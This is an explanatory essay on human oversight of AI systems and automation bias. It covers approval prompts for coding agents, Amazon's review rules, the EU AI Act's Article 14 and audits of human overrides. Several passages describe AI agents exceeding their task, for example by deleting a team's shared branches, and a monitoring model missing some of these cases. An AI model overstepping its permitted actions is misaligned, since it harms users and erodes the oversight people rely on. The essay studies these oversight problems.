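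Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also recommend a reviewer who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved, which would exclude an engineer with a deadline from approving her own agent's commands.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted the requirement from a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior executive. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had also listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but the reference was deleted.

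Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The denial is hard to reconcile with the briefing note as the newspaper quoted it, and outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without seeing the note.

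Other reports describe tighter review that applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 critical systems needed two reviews. The Stack reports that Amazon's cloud business introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a December 2025 incident that Amazon blamed on an engineer's excessive permissions rather than on the AI agent involved.

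Beebe needed approval to override her sepsis alert, whereas under a rule like the one in the briefing note, an engineer would need approval to follow the AI agent's recommendation. That should make engineers more selective about what they accept, but it also gives their senior colleague more to review. If eight engineers each submit five changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, she will have ten hours of reviewing to do every day and will be tempted to skim too.

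People who approve an AI agent's actions may also take the blame for whatever they miss. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to such people, who absorb the responsibility when a system they barely control goes wrong. They also need to be able to refuse without being penalized. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, an adviser on AI, as saying that "no one's going to push the red button" if stopping an agent carries a penalty.

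### Asking less often

The usual alternative to approving every step is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system always blocks some dangerous actions, always allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest.

Hossain and colleagues' figures show why this makes sense. Reviewers who read the summary instead of the conventional prompt took 17 seconds longer per request and stopped another 31% of unsafe requests. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, stopping one more unsafe request takes about 15 hours of extra reviewing, during which the reviewer also refuses about 190 more safe requests. If one in 50 is unsafe, it takes about 46 minutes. Careful review is well worth the time for changes to a live database, but not for edits that an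 engineer can reverse with one command.

The weakness of sorting actions by their consequences is that some end up in the wrong category. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine but can do anything written in the script. When Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools by their consequences, a rule to block a category missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it.

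People don't necessarily pay more attention when they have fewer requests to review. In another of Yan's groups, an automated reviewer let eight harmless actions through and sent ten to participants, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no better than those who had to review every action. A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests they received. They blocked the seven actions only about 40% of the time. Recruitment for that group continued after the others had closed, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

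Another option is to take the person out of most decisions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's paid individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. In the experiment with the testers, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers' refusals would have stopped only six more out of 1,053.

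Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage there because she knows what she meant to allow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

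People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, a design covered by *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans, and one decision about a plan can replace dozens about commands. But the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out in an unexpected way. An engineer who approves a plan to "clean up old branches" may mean the copies on her own computer, while the agent deletes the ones her team shares.

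## The EU rule on human oversight and designs meant to reduce over-reliance

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to let a person oversee and overrule AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

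### What Article 14 requires

The law distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system in "a safe state".

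A safe stop is easy to provide for software that ranks job applications but harder for a vehicle. In San Francisco, stalled robotaxis blocked an ambulance.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because more false matches get through when one person copies the other. For example, if each person accepts 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, both accept 16%. If the second person instead copies the first person's decision half the time, both accept 28%. National or EU law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

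Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These requirements do not apply yet. The first high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

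The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months late. They cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on the duties will come later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the draft could extend the rules to general-purpose chatbots and agents whose documentation does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by putting a human in charge.

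### What the rule leaves open

Article 14 requires providers to make people aware of automation bias, not to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just issue a notice. They argue this would not be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

Two experiments give good reason to doubt that a notice would work. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment followed a false message despite a reminder of the other signs, and Skitka's students followed their aid although they knew it could be wrong.

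A warning about over-reliance could also do harm where people already trust a system too little. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, participants would have done best to accept all of the system's answers, and a warning might have made them reject more correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider may prefer this kind of mistake, because needless overrides harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about, while the provider has complied with the law. They suggest that the EU may have chosen to accept some human error to keep machines from taking over decisions.

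The causes of over-reliance are mostly outside the provider's control. The provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews, how much time they get and what happens to them if they are wrong. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time or a maximum workload, or forbids employers from penalising overrides. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

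The words "authority" and "support" might fill some of these gaps. Suppose Beebe worked in Europe and her sepsis alert counted as high-risk AI. If she needed a physician's signature to depart from the alert, she would hardly have the authority to override it. The hospital could give her that authority, or it could name the physician as the overseer and leave Beebe's authority unchanged. The physician would then have the authority, but might not have the time if she were responsible for 40 nurses' alerts.

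Enforcement would be difficult too. A court usually examines one decision, and wrongly accepting one recommendation does not prove automation bias. The person may have been tired or badly informed, or may have made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

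EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and it may turn out to be stricter than the AI Act. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the agency's score had decisively shaped the final decision, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law.

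### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* adds a step to a task to make people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues studied designs in which people had to make their own decision first or wait for the recommendation to appear. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Beyond Recommendations* and conclude that such designs work but make the tool less pleasant to use. They also note that people get no help from the AI while they form their own view.

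In the timed part of Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who answered before seeing the advice scored 0.03 points more per patient but took 17 seconds longer. At that rate, one more correct prescription takes over nine minutes of extra work. That may be well worth it for a cancer diagnosis, but a pilot with five seconds to respond to a collision warning doesn't have time to decide before seeing the advice.

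Having people decide before they see the AI's advice doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors answered first but still gave up about a third of their initially correct answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether answering first helped. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found that AI improved diagnosis in both.

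The best argument for having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice may be that it leaves a record. If a hospital stores a doctor's first answer, it can see how often the AI changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. If the system shows its advice immediately, the hospital can't tell whether a doctor who agreed with the AI reached the same answer herself or relied on it.

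### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations are the most common alternative, but according to Zhang and colleagues, they often encourage blind trust, even among experts. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task. Similarly, in Fok and Weld's maze example, checking a highlighted route is easier than solving the maze.

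Making a recommendation easier to check is not quite enough to reduce over-reliance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that following a recommendation without checking it has an expected loss equivalent to 20 seconds of the operator's time, and that she would find any error either by checking the explanation or by doing the task herself.

| Time to do the task | Time to check the explanation | Her best choice |
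|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | No explanation | Follow without checking |
| 60 seconds | 40 seconds | Follow without checking |
| 60 seconds | 15 seconds | Check the explanation |
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | Do the task herself |

The explanation prevents errors only in the third row. In the second row, checking the explanation is easier than doing the task but still takes more time than it is worth. If higher stakes raised the expected loss to 50 seconds, she would check in the second row too.

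The calculation assumes that an operator has time to spare. If the deployer gives her ten seconds per case, the explanation in the third row is useless, however well the provider designed it.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that real jobs often meet Vasconcelos's conditions. They are more hopeful about showing how confident the AI is, which has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it. But this works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, and models can be wrong with high confidence.

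### Helping pilots before the emergency

Another approach is to help people gather information instead of giving them a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. The pilots flew a desktop simulator with a tablet beside it. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so the results concern the design of the advice rather than machine learning.

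All four versions of the tool displayed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance, and the plain version had nothing else. A second version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. A third, called *continuous support*, made no recommendations but was available during normal flight and highlighted possible problems such as a wet runway. The fourth combined the highlights in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency. Eight pilots used each version.

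In the scenario designed to test over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other flights that would also head there. The researchers had told pilots that the tool used only the information in the table. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

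| Version | Over-reliant pilots | Time saved after an engine failure, compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations significantly increased over-reliance compared with the plain table. Pilots with both kinds of support did better than those with recommendations alone, but with eight pilots in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time, based on a test like the one the researchers used for the other comparisons.

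Continuous support gave no recommendation, but it still biased some pilots' decisions. The tool highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots were reluctant to choose Berlin even though they thought the runway was fine. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said. Pilots with the plain table saw the same information without the colour and mostly dismissed it.

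The mistake was also less serious than "over-reliance" may suggest. Pilots who asked for the airline's preferences heard that Hanover was one of three acceptable choices, and on a real flight, air traffic control would have told them it was filling up. But they would have lost time and fuel before they found out.

Another scenario shows why the researchers were right not to count every acceptance as reliance. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the tool recommended Casablanca to half of the 32 pilots. In all, 31 pilots chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer, including 15 of the 16 whose tool made no recommendation. The researchers had expected pilots to object, because a focus group had preferred to stay in Europe.

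Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both recommendations and continuous support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to start checking the recommendation when the passenger was already ill.

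The recorded times leave out this preparation, because the clock started only when pilots called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode. But thinking about airports in calm weather causes almost no delay, and continuous support moves the checking to a time when the pilot has time for it. This doesn't help if she prepared for a different emergency. In the Hamburg scenario, most pilots had planned for a quick landing when they needed an airport near their destination, and no version of the tool was significantly faster.

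Pilots most liked having all the information in one place, which even the plain version provided. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the AI had reached its conclusions, the question most research on explanations tries to answer.

A few pilots also changed the tool's criteria until it recommended the airport they already preferred, then took this as confirmation. Adjustable criteria give pilots more control and may help them think, but a recommendation produced this way isn't independent support for their choice.

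### Fewer choices and less responsibility

A system can also prevent mistakes by removing bad options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. For each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The right action was always available in the first nine videos.

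People with only one available action made better decisions and felt less morally responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six. Accuracy and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups.

Participants surprisingly did no better with two options than with six, even though random guessing would be right half the time instead of one time in six. Perhaps the AI mostly removed actions that people would not have chosen anyway. Safety improved only when participants had no real decision left. They could still reject every action, but that would not have saved the drone, and they did so in only about 3% of decisions.

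Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require a human in such a system at all. A person only adds delay if the AI is reliably right. If the AI is sometimes wrong, that person needs a workable alternative and enough time to recognise it. The AI in their experiment never removed the right action while leaving a wrong one, so the results don't show how people would cope if it did.

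Feeling responsible is also different from being able to prevent harm. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so people with six options were no more able to prevent it than people with one. Yet those with six options reported feeling more responsible in the questionnaire that followed. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided, but a long list of useless options could also make people accept blame for something they did not control.

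In the accountability experiments, people who felt accountable checked the automation more. But if overseers lack the time or means to act on that feeling, an employer that makes them feel more responsible will only make them feel guiltier.

### The moral crumple zone

Such overseers can end up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

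The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the Patriot shootdown of the Navy jet may be an example. The term means that a person's share of the blame is larger than their share of the control. It can apply even to someone who made a mistake, as the director did.

Article 14 could make this worse if companies do only the minimum. A provider that had warned a loan officer about automation bias could cite the warning after she accepted a bad recommendation, and her employer could point out that she had the authority to override it. Both statements would be true even if she had only 20 seconds per application and her colleagues had lost their bonuses for overriding too often.

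### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) objects to human oversight rules more generally. He argues that people often can't do what the rules expect, and that the rules then help to legitimise flawed systems. An agency that should never have bought a tool can defend it by saying that a human makes the final decision. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence about how it works in practice before a democratic body decides whether to allow it.

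The experiments and field studies give Green considerable support. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and about 90% of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse choices than the algorithm when they overrode it. If a city bought a poor algorithm assuming that judges would correct it, defendants would have little protection.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't use human oversight alone to avoid the high-risk rules, which closes one of the loopholes that worry Green. But Laux and Ruschemeier identify another in the AI Act, which exempts some systems that are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies, and a system meant only to support a decision may still determine it if people rely on it too much.

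Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that oversight is sometimes impossible. But they think it can work if the people doing it have the right skills, enough time and resources, clear duties and the power to act on what they find. They judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, so having a person present is not enough.

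They also divide the work between several people. A radiologist may correct one report, while a developer looks for patterns across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained. Beebe could dispute one sepsis alert, but only someone who examined the alerts for many leukaemia patients could find out whether the algorithm misjudged them. This answers part of Green's objection, because the person at the bedside doesn't have to compensate for every flaw in the system.

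Gaube and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, so their paper isn't evidence that hospitals or courts can meet these conditions. Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but Green wants it before an agency may use the system. Requiring evidence first seems right where errors are serious and hard to reverse. But if a tool sorts job applications that a company would otherwise sort badly by hand, a supervised trial may be the only way to get the evidence.

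### How to audit human oversight

An audit would have to count good and bad overrides separately. In an invented example, two branches of a bank each receive 1,000 loan recommendations, and an auditor who re-examines every file finds that 50 were wrong in each branch. Each branch overrode 50 recommendations, so both have an adherence rate of 95%. As in the earlier example, the loss is 100 for following a wrong recommendation and 20 for overriding a right one.

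| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Loss from remaining errors | 1,200 | 5,400 |
| Average review time | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

Without human review, the loss would be 5,000. The first branch prevents most of it with about 17 hours of work. The second does less than three hours of work and increases the loss, although its staff override just as often and have the same formal authority.

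Re-examining all 1,000 files at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. The auditor could instead check all 50 overrides and a random fifth of the 950 accepted recommendations, which would take 60 hours. Her check must include accepted recommendations, whereas the hospital audits examined only overridden alerts. But the sample from the first branch would contain only about two of its ten missed errors, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

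A bank can plant errors to help estimate how often its staff catch wrong recommendations. If it adds 50 recommendations it knows are wrong and staff catch 40, the true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. With only ten planted errors, the range would be far wider. The bank should spread them over several months, because people who see an error every few minutes will be unusually alert. It also has to intercept each one before a customer gets the wrong decision.

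The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught far more spelling mistakes than errors that required knowledge of the rules, so an audit that planted only obvious mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Some of the planted errors should arrive on the busiest days, when reviewers have the least time.

For some decisions, the auditor must first decide what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. The employer may still think the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. An auditor who chooses the standard only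 after seeing the overrides can make almost any reviewer look good or bad.

Review times help explain the results. If the second branch's staff took ten seconds because their manager gave them 80 files an hour on top of their other work, the bank should reduce the workload before it retrains anyone. If they had plenty of time, they may lack the knowledge to spot the errors. If they noticed the planted errors but accepted them anyway, the auditor should ask what happened to the last person who overrode a recommendation and was wrong.

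Laux and Ruschemeier consider this kind of testing a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it for every high-risk system. A less demanding rule could require it only where a wrong decision does serious harm, and let other deployers use a checklist of known causes of over-reliance. But those deployers could pass a checklist about training and authority and still make worse decisions than the software would alone.
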